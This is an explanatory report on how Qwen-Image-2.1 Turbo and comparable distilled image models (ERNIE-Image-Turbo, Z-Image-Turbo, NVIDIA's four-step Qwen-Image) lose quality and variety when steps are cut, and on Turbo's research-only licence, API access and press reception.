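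### ERNIE-Image-Turbo

Baidu's ERNIE-Image, which has 8 billion parameters, typically takes 50 steps, while ERNIE-Image-Turbo takes eight. Baidu tested both on GenEval, a 2023 benchmark by Dhruba Ghosh and colleagues that checks whether a picture contains what the prompt describes. The prompts are short and literal, like "a green cup and a yellow chair". An object detector looks for the objects, and software checks their number, colour and position, so a dull picture can get full marks. Each model generates four pictures for each of 553 prompts, or 2,212 in total, according to *Distill to Loop* (2026), a paper on shrinking image models by reusing their layers.

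These are the scores without Baidu's prompt enhancer, a small language model that expands short requests before they reach the image model.

| GenEval test | ERNIE-Image | ERNIE-Image-Turbo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0 |
| Two objects | 0.9596 | 0.9621 | +0.0025 |
| Counting | 0.7781 | 0.7906 | +0.0125 |
| Colours | 0.9282 | 0.9202 | −0.0080 |
| Position | 0.8550 | 0.7975 | −0.0575 |
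| Attribute binding | 0.7925 | 0.7300 | −0.0625 |
| Average | 0.8856 | 0.8667 | −0.0189 |

The fast model still draws the right objects in the right numbers, but it more often puts them in the wrong places. It also more often gives an object the wrong colour when the prompt names two objects with different colours, which the attribute binding test measures. These declines are hard to see in the average because scores on four of the six tests barely changed.

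The attribute-binding scores are consistent with 400 pictures per model, with 317 correct for the original and 292 for the fast version. If each picture were an independent trial, the gaps in attribute binding and position would each be about two standard errors, so chance could explain part of either. With the prompt enhancer on, the position score still fell by almost 7 points, but the attribute-binding score fell by only 2.

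One possible cause is that a few-step model settles the layout very early. *A Better Critic Matters for Distribution Matching Distillation* shows images from a four-step student of SDXL in which the first step fixed the overall colours and layout, and the later steps mostly repaired details such as a face and a wheel. If the first step puts the green on the chair, the later steps may not move it to the cup.

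Human ratings showed larger losses than GenEval scores did. For the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), Baidu's evaluation team had participants pass or fail images from anonymized models in seven categories.

| Heading | ERNIE-Image, % passed | ERNIE-Image-Turbo, % passed |
|---|---|---|
| Style match | 84.8 | 74.7 |
| Physical consistency | 92.6 | 83.6 |
| Aesthetic design | 83.0 | 75.6 |
| Spatial structure | 89.9 | 83.3 |
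| Creativity | 62.8 | 57.1 |
| World understanding | 94.1 | 90.2 |
| Accuracy of knowledge | 95.2 | 94.6 |

The overall rating fell from 5.07 to 4.65. That put the fast model behind Qwen-Image-2512 (an update of the first Qwen-Image), which the original ERNIE-Image had beaten. The percentages are consistent with 336 judgements per heading, enough that the three largest drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

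On its model card, Baidu describes the fast version as having "higher aesthetics" but gives no aesthetic score. In Baidu's own evaluation, participants passed fewer of the fast version's pictures on aesthetic design.

These losses occurred even though Baidu designed its training method to limit them. The ERNIE team had found that a student with a single teacher tends to lose some abilities when the training data are very mixed. It therefore used several specialist teachers, including one for lettering and one for digital art, and weighted their predictions according to the prompt and the noise level. For example, a layout specialist could guide the early, noisy stage and a texture specialist the later stage. The team didn't publish scores for a student with one teacher, so the benefit of using several is unknown.

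### Z-Image-Turbo

Alibaba's 6-billion-parameter Z-Image needs about 100 function evaluations per image with guidance, while Z-Image-Turbo needs eight. According to the *Z-Image* report, the team's first attempt, using ordinary DMD, blurred textures and shifted colours. Decoupled DMD fixed both problems, and the team then added reinforcement learning, partly to reward correct lettering and object counts.

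The original model that the team distilled hadn't had this reinforcement learning. The published scores therefore combine any loss from distillation with any gain from the later training, and distillation alone may have reduced quality by more than the scores show.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Z-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Objects, colours and positions | 0.84 | 0.82 |
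| DPG-Bench | Long, detailed prompts | 88.14 | 84.86 |
| TIIF, short prompts | Following instructions | 80.20 | 77.73 |
| CVTG-2K | Share of English words spelled correctly | 0.867 | 0.859 |
| LongText-Bench, English | Long passages of text | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| PRISM-Bench, English | Match with the prompt | 74.9 | 74.5 |
| PRISM-Bench, English | Aesthetics | 76.2 | 80.3 |

Z-Image-Turbo's pictures are more attractive than those of its 100-evaluation teacher but follow the prompt a little less closely. The team writes that they are "indistinguishable" from the teacher's and often look better. The aesthetics score supports the second claim, but the drop on DPG-Bench shows that the two models differ on prompts with many details.

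Attribute binding again dropped the most on GenEval, from 0.77 to 0.68, while position rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Attribute binding is a more convincing warning sign than position because it fell for two companies that used different teacher models and data.

The evidence on lettering is less consistent. Z-Image-Turbo's English text score rose from 0.987 to 0.994 on OneIG-Bench, but its score on the text part of TIIF fell from 94.8 to 83.7 with short prompts. ERNIE-Image-Turbo averaged 0.964 on LongText-Bench without the prompt enhancer, almost the same as before distillation. Neither result shows that distillation alone preserves lettering, because Baidu included a lettering specialist among ERNIE-Image-Turbo's teachers and Alibaba rewarded Z-Image-Turbo for correct lettering after distillation.

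### NVIDIA's Qwen-Image-Flash

NVIDIA used DMD2 to distill the first, 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image into a four-step model. It had Qwen-Image generate a picture for each prompt it took from a public collection, then trained on a subset of the resulting million prompt-image pairs. As the teacher, Qwen-Image used a guidance weight of 4.

NVIDIA compared the two models on the Qwen team's benchmark, Qwen-Image-Bench, where the original scored 49.07 and NVIDIA's version scored 47.08. Qwen-Image-Lightning, another fast version of the same model, scored 46.98. On OneIG-Bench, the original averaged 0.533 and NVIDIA's version 0.519. NVIDIA published only the averages, so it is unclear which abilities suffered.

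Each row below compares a fast model with its original using scores reported by the same developer, because different laboratories can report different scores for the same model. Alibaba and Baidu both list the original Qwen-Image at 0.539 on OneIG-Bench, which is 0.006 above NVIDIA's figure. That difference is almost half the loss NVIDIA measured.

| | ERNIE-Image-Turbo | Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen-Image-Flash (NVIDIA) |
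|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 6 billion | 20 billion |
| Original model | 50 steps | About 100 evaluations | 50 steps, 100 evaluations in the sample code |
| Fast model | 8 steps | 8 evaluations | 4 steps |
| Method | DMD with several teachers, reinforcement learning | Decoupled DMD, reinforcement learning | DMD2 |
| Licence | Open weights | Open weights | NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, commercial use allowed |
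| GenEval | 0.886 → 0.867 | 0.84 → 0.82 | Not published |
| OneIG-Bench, English | 0.554 → 0.534 | 0.546 → 0.528 | 0.533 → 0.519 |
| Qwen-Image-Bench | Not published | Not published | 49.07 → 47.08 |

### Less variety between pictures

Diversity, one of the five OneIG-Bench scores, measures how much the pictures for a single prompt differ. Lower diversity accounts for about half of the drop in ERNIE-Image-Turbo's overall score on the English version and about three-fifths of the drop in Z-Image-Turbo's.

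| Test | Original | Fast version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-Image, English | 0.169 | 0.123 | −27% |
| ERNIE-Image, Chinese | 0.177 | 0.132 | −26% |
| ERNIE-Image, English, enhanced prompts | 0.241 | 0.221 | −8% |
| Z-Image, English | 0.194 | 0.139 | −28% |
| Z-Image, Chinese | 0.243 | 0.134 | −45% |

In the third row, the fast ERNIE model with enhanced prompts produced more varied images than the original model did without them, presumably because the enhancer wrote a different description for each picture. Someone who gets five similar kitchens from a fast model might get more variety by asking a language model for five different descriptions of a kitchen and using those as prompts.

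Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *1.x-Distill*, measured the same problem on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a 2-billion-parameter model that takes 28 guided steps. For each of 1,000 prompts, they made four pictures from different seeds. They then averaged the LPIPS difference over every pair of pictures for the same prompt. Unsloth used the same measure for compression, but here a higher score is better because the pictures are supposed to differ.

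| Model | Function evaluations | Average LPIPS between pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56 | 0.659 |
| Flash Diffusion | 4 | 0.616 |
| TDM | 4 | 0.630 |
| 1.x-Distill | 1.75 | 0.643 |

(The last student takes two steps but skips part of the network in the second, hence the fraction.)

The TDM student was less varied than its teacher but scored higher on HPSv2, a preference measure (31.8 against 30.7). The 1.x-Distill student also lost variety and gained on HPSv2. So Qwen's Turbo could still have lost variety, even though Zhao and colleagues found level preference scores for it.

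Li, Wen and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the teacher's guidance. When training has added a lot of noise to the student's picture, many layouts are still possible, but strong guidance steers the student towards the most typical ones, so it learns to produce those and rarely produces the others. The researchers therefore turned guidance off at noise levels above 0.94 and kept the guidance weight at 7 below that. Lowering the threshold below 0.92 clearly reduced picture quality, because the student needs guidance to learn detail and to follow the prompt.

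They support this change with pictures made with and without it, and the layouts are visibly more diverse with it. The LPIPS table doesn't isolate the change's effect, because the three students also differ in other parts of their training.

This explanation may not apply to Turbo, because Qwen may have distilled it without guidance. But if the 40-step model learned the effect of guidance during its own training, it may have lost some variety before the distillation.

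### Does the student repeat its teacher's pictures?

DMD leaves a student free to pair any starting noise with any picture. Li, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?*, found that some students don't use this freedom. They turn each grid of noise into nearly the same picture as the teacher does, which the researchers call copying. (It has nothing to do with copying training images or a user's reference picture.)

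To measure copying, the researchers took the average squared difference between the pictures that the teacher and student made from the same noise. They divided it by the smallest average they could get by re-pairing the two sets of pictures, then subtracted 1. A result of 0 means that no other pairing gives a smaller average, so the student copies the teacher.

Suppose a teacher outputs only +1 and −1, and its student outputs only +0.9 and −0.9. If their signs always match for the same noise, the average squared difference is 0.01, the smallest possible, and the result is 0.01/0.01 − 1 = 0. If their signs are always opposite, the average is 1.9² = 3.61, and the result is 3.61/0.01 − 1 = 360.

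The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. The researchers saved the teacher at several points in its training and distilled a one-step student from each version. For comparison, they trained a student on two-dimensional points arranged in a chessboard pattern.

| Data | Teacher's training rounds | Result (0 = copying) |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | Not given | 8.55 |
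| Digits | 1,024 | 1.05 |
| Digits | 2,048 | 0.39 |
| Digits | 4,096 | 0.24 |
| Digits | 8,192 | 0.04 |

The chessboard student rearranged the pairs freely, while the student of the best-trained digit teacher kept almost all of them. The researchers also saw strong copying on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures. Copying appeared even without a loss that directly rewards it, and the digit teachers hadn't memorised their training images, so the researchers ruled out both explanations. They propose instead that complex data leave a student few ways to rearrange the pairs gradually without spoiling the overall distribution, but describe the evidence as mostly correlational.

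It is unclear whether large text-to-image models behave the same way, because the researchers tested nothing larger than these 64-by-64-pixel pictures.

Copying isn't necessarily a fault, despite the word "lazy" in the title. A student that reproduced every pairing exactly would keep all of its teacher's variety. A user could also preview many seeds in eight steps, then run the best one through the 40-step model for a more polished version of the same picture. If the student rearranged the pairs, the 40-step model would return a different picture.

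### How far these results apply to Turbo

Turbo's losses could be smaller than these models' because it had less to compress. It cuts the number of function evaluations fivefold, whereas Z-Image-Turbo cuts it more than twelvefold and NVIDIA's model 25-fold, measured against the original's sample code. Those two models also had to learn to reproduce the effect of guidance, which the 40-step Qwen model doesn't normally use.

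The loss also depends on how the model is trained. In *A Better Critic Matters for Distribution Matching Distillation*, a four-step FLUX.2 student with 4 billion parameters scored 81.58 on DPG-Bench after training with a teacher and a fake score model of its own size. The same student scored 85.28 when the teacher and fake score model had 32 billion parameters each and the fake score model also received the step it was evaluating as input. That gain of 3.7 points, with no change in the student's size or number of steps, is larger than the 3.3 points that Z-Image lost on the same benchmark. Without knowing Qwen's training method, nobody can infer Turbo's loss from another model's scores.

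The other models are more useful as a guide to what to test in Turbo. Both eight-step models among them produced less varied images and got worse at attribute binding. A tester could check for both problems by giving Turbo and the 40-step model the same prompts describing two differently coloured objects, making several pictures from each prompt, and counting the swapped colours and repeated layouts.

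These results are weak evidence of how cutting steps affects editing. The ERNIE models and Z-Image-Turbo only generate pictures from text, and NVIDIA lists editing as outside the intended use of its model. Turbo has to generate and edit images with one set of weights, so it could lose editing abilities that the others never had.

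## On what terms was Turbo released, and how was it received?

Anyone with a suitable computer can run those tests for free, because Turbo's licence allows research and evaluation. A shop that wants to make product pictures with Turbo must either get a separate licence from Alibaba or pay to use the model on Alibaba's servers.

### What the research licence allows

Qwen tags Turbo on Hugging Face as "qwen-research", for the Qwen Research License. Unsloth put the same tag on its compressed copy of the 40-step model. Gen-ai.news reported in September that commercial use of the 40-step model requires a separate licence from Qwen.

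Alibaba Cloud wrote an early form of the licence, the *Tongyi Qianwen RESEARCH LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023), for its language models. (Tongyi Qianwen is Qwen's Chinese name.) Qwen issued a newer version in 2024 with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. The copy that jklj077 posted in *Update LICENSE* has almost the same closing clauses as the 2023 text, so Turbo's terms are probably similar, though individual clauses may differ.

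The 2023 text grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the model for non-commercial purposes, which it defines as research or evaluation. This excludes a charity that prints Turbo's pictures on its leaflets, even though it makes no profit. A large company can still test the model on its own catalogue before deciding whether to ask for a commercial licence.

People who pass the model on must include the licence, keep Alibaba Cloud's copyright notice and mark the files they changed. They own their modifications, while Alibaba Cloud keeps ownership of the original. A furniture shop that fine-tuned Turbo on photographs of its chairs would own its changes but would still need Alibaba's permission to use the result in its advertising.

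Users also lose the licence on the day they sue Alibaba Cloud, or anybody else, claiming that the model or its output infringes their intellectual property. A photographer who sued over pictures that resembled their own, for example, would have to stop using Turbo. Users must also defend Alibaba Cloud against third-party claims that arise from their use of the model. Chinese law governs the agreement, and the courts of Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, hear any dispute.

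The 2023 text also bans using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. It's unclear whether this ban applies to Turbo, because Alibaba Cloud wrote it for language models and it isn't among the closing clauses known to appear in both the 2023 and 2024 versions.

### Open weights, but not open source

Qwen released the first Qwen-Image in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. VentureBeat reported at the time that the licence allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, as long as users give attribution and include the licence text. Companies could therefore adopt the model without paying Alibaba or asking its permission.

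The table compares the two licences in some ordinary cases, assuming that Turbo's licence keeps the 2023 definition of "non-commercial".

| Use | Research licence | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing Turbo with the 40-step model for a paper | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing it on a company's product photographs before buying a licence | Allowed, as evaluation | Allowed |
| Publishing a compressed copy for researchers | Allowed, with the licence and notices | Allowed, with the licence and notices |
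| Making a birthday card for a friend | Not clearly covered | Allowed |
| Selling posters made on one's own computer | Needs a separate licence | Allowed |
| Running a paid image service | Needs a separate licence | Allowed |

The difference also affects what other developers can build. NVIDIA distilled the first Qwen-Image into a four-step model and offers it for commercial use. A company that did the same with Qwen-Image-2.1 could share the result with researchers, but couldn't offer it for commercial use unless it had commercial rights itself.

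Turbo has open weights because anyone can download its parameters. The usual definition of open source, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, also requires a licence that allows use in any field, including business, so a research-only licence doesn't qualify.

Turbo also falls short of open source in a more practical sense, because Qwen hasn't explained how it trained the model. Programmers value source code because it lets them see how a program works and rebuild it. Downloaded weights let people run a model and train it further, but they don't reveal the data or procedure that produced it, so outsiders couldn't repeat Qwen's work even if the licence were Apache 2.0.

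Press reports and catalogues often miss the distinction. TechNode called the 40-step model "open-source" in September. LLM Reference's *Qwen Image Models by Alibaba*, a third-party catalogue, labels the whole family, including Turbo, as Apache 2.0 with commercial use permitted. That contradicts Qwen's own tag, and a business that relied on the catalogue could use Turbo without a valid licence. Chinese reports of the launch mostly describe Turbo's weights as 开放 ("opened"), but the summary attached to 杨's article uses 开源 ("open source").

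The research licence is more restrictive than the one the first Qwen-Image had. According to *Qwen Image Explained* (2026), a guide from invideo, a company that sells video software, every Qwen image model up to December 2025 came with Apache 2.0 weights. Qwen-Image-2.0, which followed in February, was available only through Alibaba's own services, at least until August. Version 2.1 therefore gave people a recent Qwen image model they could run at home, but anyone who wants to build a business on one may be better off with an older release.

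Alibaba still uses Apache 2.0 for some models. In August 2026 it released Qwen3.8-27B, a medium-sized language model, under that licence but wrote a custom one for the much larger Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The custom licence exempts internal use and requires a separate agreement only from certain AI businesses with revenue above $50 million in a 12-month period. Turbo's licence is stricter for small firms. A designer working alone could use the larger language model commercially for free but would need permission to sell a poster made with a downloaded copy of Turbo.

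### Paying to use Turbo on Alibaba's servers

Businesses can also use Turbo through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to Alibaba's computers and get pictures back. When gen-ai.news reported the release of the weights on 9 October, it mentioned a hosted API for Turbo. It didn't name the service, but Alibaba usually offers such models through Alibaba Cloud Model Studio.

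Two days later, Qwen added APIs for Turbo and another model, Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro, to 千问 AI 平台, its Chinese platform for developers. 杨 reports that the service is meant for design, online retail and content creation, and that customers don't have to install or maintain the model. According to the announcement, the weights were released at the same time, which is why Chinese reports date the release to 11 October although the files were already out.

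None of the launch reports gives a price for either API. The nearest published price is for the older Qwen-Image-2.0, which Qwen's Chinese platform lists at ¥0.2 (about three US cents) per picture and describes as the accelerated version in its series. The platform limits customers to 120 requests a minute. Turbo could cost more or less than Qwen-Image-2.0. Running fewer steps lowers Alibaba's computing costs, but the company decides how much of the saving to pass on.

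Paying for the API probably doesn't give a business the right to run the downloaded weights commercially. Under both the 2023 licence and the closing clauses of the 2024 version, any other arrangement with Alibaba is separate from the licence.

#### Is Pro the same network?

Alibaba doesn't appear to have disclosed whether Pro is the 40-step model under another name. 杨 links the 7-billion-parameter design to Turbo but doesn't give Pro's size. LLM Reference lists Pro as available only through an API and leaves its parameter count blank.

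Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-image-2.0-pro* describes the Pro model of the previous series as the full-featured version, with that series' best text rendering and most lifelike textures. The plain Qwen-Image-2.0 was the fast version. If Alibaba kept the pattern, 2.1 Pro is meant to produce higher-quality images than Turbo. Alibaba could achieve that by using a larger network, training the 7-billion-parameter network further, or running the 40-step weights with a better prompt rewriter.

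Customers could test whether 2.1 Pro responds to negative prompts, which Alibaba Cloud lists as a feature of the older Pro model. These prompts have no effect on the downloadable 40-step model at its default settings, because it runs without guidance. If 2.1 Pro does respond, it must use guidance or handle negative prompts in some other way. It would then differ from the downloadable model at its default settings, but the two could still have the same weights.

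Alibaba has not explained what Pro is, so comparing the two APIs can show which service makes better pictures, but not how much quality was lost by cutting the steps from 40 to eight. Measuring that loss requires comparing the two downloadable models.

### Press coverage

Most of the Chinese coverage repeats Qwen's announcement. Business news site 界面's *Qwen-Image-2.1Pro和Turbo API上线千问AI平台* (2026) and technology site 钛媒体's *Qwen-Image-2.1Pro和Turbo API上线千问AI平台* both appeared at 16:15 on 11 October and consist of the same three sentences, so they shouldn't count as independent reports.

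DoNews' *千问上线Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro与Turbo API* (2026) appeared in the same minute and carries a notice that an AI model generated the text. It reports "significantly" better consistency when the new models edit people and products. 杨's longer article, published on the same site four hours later, says only that version 2.1 strengthened this consistency. Neither gives a measurement, so the stronger wording isn't evidence of a larger improvement. 杨 adds details about features and possible uses but no test of the model.

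In English, gen-ai.news summarised a story from MarkTechPost, another AI news site. It wrote that the fivefold cut in steps directly reduces computing time and cost, but gave no timings or prices. RuntimeWire was more cautious and rightly noted that a step count alone doesn't establish speed, cost or quality. Work that happens once per picture limits the gain in speed, Alibaba sets the price of the API, and a model can produce bad pictures in any number of steps.

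gen-ai.news also called eight steps competitive with other fast models. That is fair if the comparison is with Z-Image-Turbo or ERNIE-Image-Turbo, which take about as many, but several developers have published four-step models. Its most useful remark is that the practical question is how well Turbo's quality holds up against the 40-step model across varied prompts and edits. The article doesn't try to answer it.

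The first Qwen-Image got closer scrutiny in 2025, when a VentureBeat reporter tried it through Qwen's chatbot. It repeatedly made errors in following prompts and writing text, even after the reporter reworded the requests. The reporter judged it not noticeably better in these respects than Midjourney, a popular commercial image generator. This brief, informal test of a different model isn't evidence of Turbo's quality, but it gave readers an independent assessment, which the developer's announcement hadn't.

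The boldest press claims about version 2.1 date from September and concern the 40-step model. Tom's Hardware and gen-ai.news both reported that it matched or surpassed closed rivals, but their articles mostly relay Alibaba's own results. A reader searching for "Qwen-Image-2.1" could easily mistake them for reviews of Turbo.

### Likes, copies and discussion threads

By 11 October, two days after the release, Qwen's Hugging Face page for Turbo had 496 likes and five discussion threads. Users can like a model without downloading it, so the number of likes measures interest better than it measures use or satisfaction.

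A set of compressed copies published by abenzerps had about 5,660 likes and 50 threads by 5 November. That is more than ten times the likes counted on Qwen's original page, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Qwen's was recorded 25 days earlier. At its early rate of about 248 likes a day, Qwen's page would have had around 6,700 by 5 November, though that rate probably didn't last.

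Still, thousands of likes for unofficial copies suggest considerable demand for a version that fits on ordinary computers. abenzerps tags the copies for ComfyUI, a program in which users build an image-making process by connecting boxes that each do one task, such as loading the model or decoding the latent. The page also has a section for the text encoders and VAE, which users need as well. Unsloth had already listed ComfyUI among the programs that could run its compressed copy of the 40-step model. Turbo has the same architecture as that model, which probably made it easier to support.

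(Unsloth's copy had 19 likes on 22 September, the day after TechNode reported the model's release. That is too early a count to show whether Turbo interested people more than the 40-step model did.)

The number of threads is an even weaker guide to opinion, since a thread can be a bug report, a request for another file format or a thank-you. Popular models also tend to collect more complaints because more people run them. Fifty threads on abenzerps's page could be about the compressed files rather than the quality of Qwen's original.

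Detailed praise or criticism of Turbo from named users is hard to find in English or Chinese. Users' opinions of the 40-step September model are not a substitute. Praise for that model's posters doesn't show how lettering looks after eight steps, though complaints about its licence would apply equally to Turbo.

### Use in research

Researchers examined Turbo more closely than the press did. Within weeks of its release, Zhao and colleagues used it as a reference point in their paper on four-step models, with the scores described earlier.

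The comparison was possible because the weights were open, so the researchers could control the starting noise, guidance and prompt rewriting for both models. A hosted API may hide such settings or change them without notice. The 2023 licence would allow this kind of work for research purposes, including training new student models from the 40-step model. This should apply even to a commercial laboratory such as StepFun, where some of the team work.

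Other work, including *UniEvo-VL* and that of Quadric's engineers, has used the 40-step model instead. The slower model is often the better teacher for distillation research, because a student distilled from Turbo could also lack whatever Turbo had already lost.
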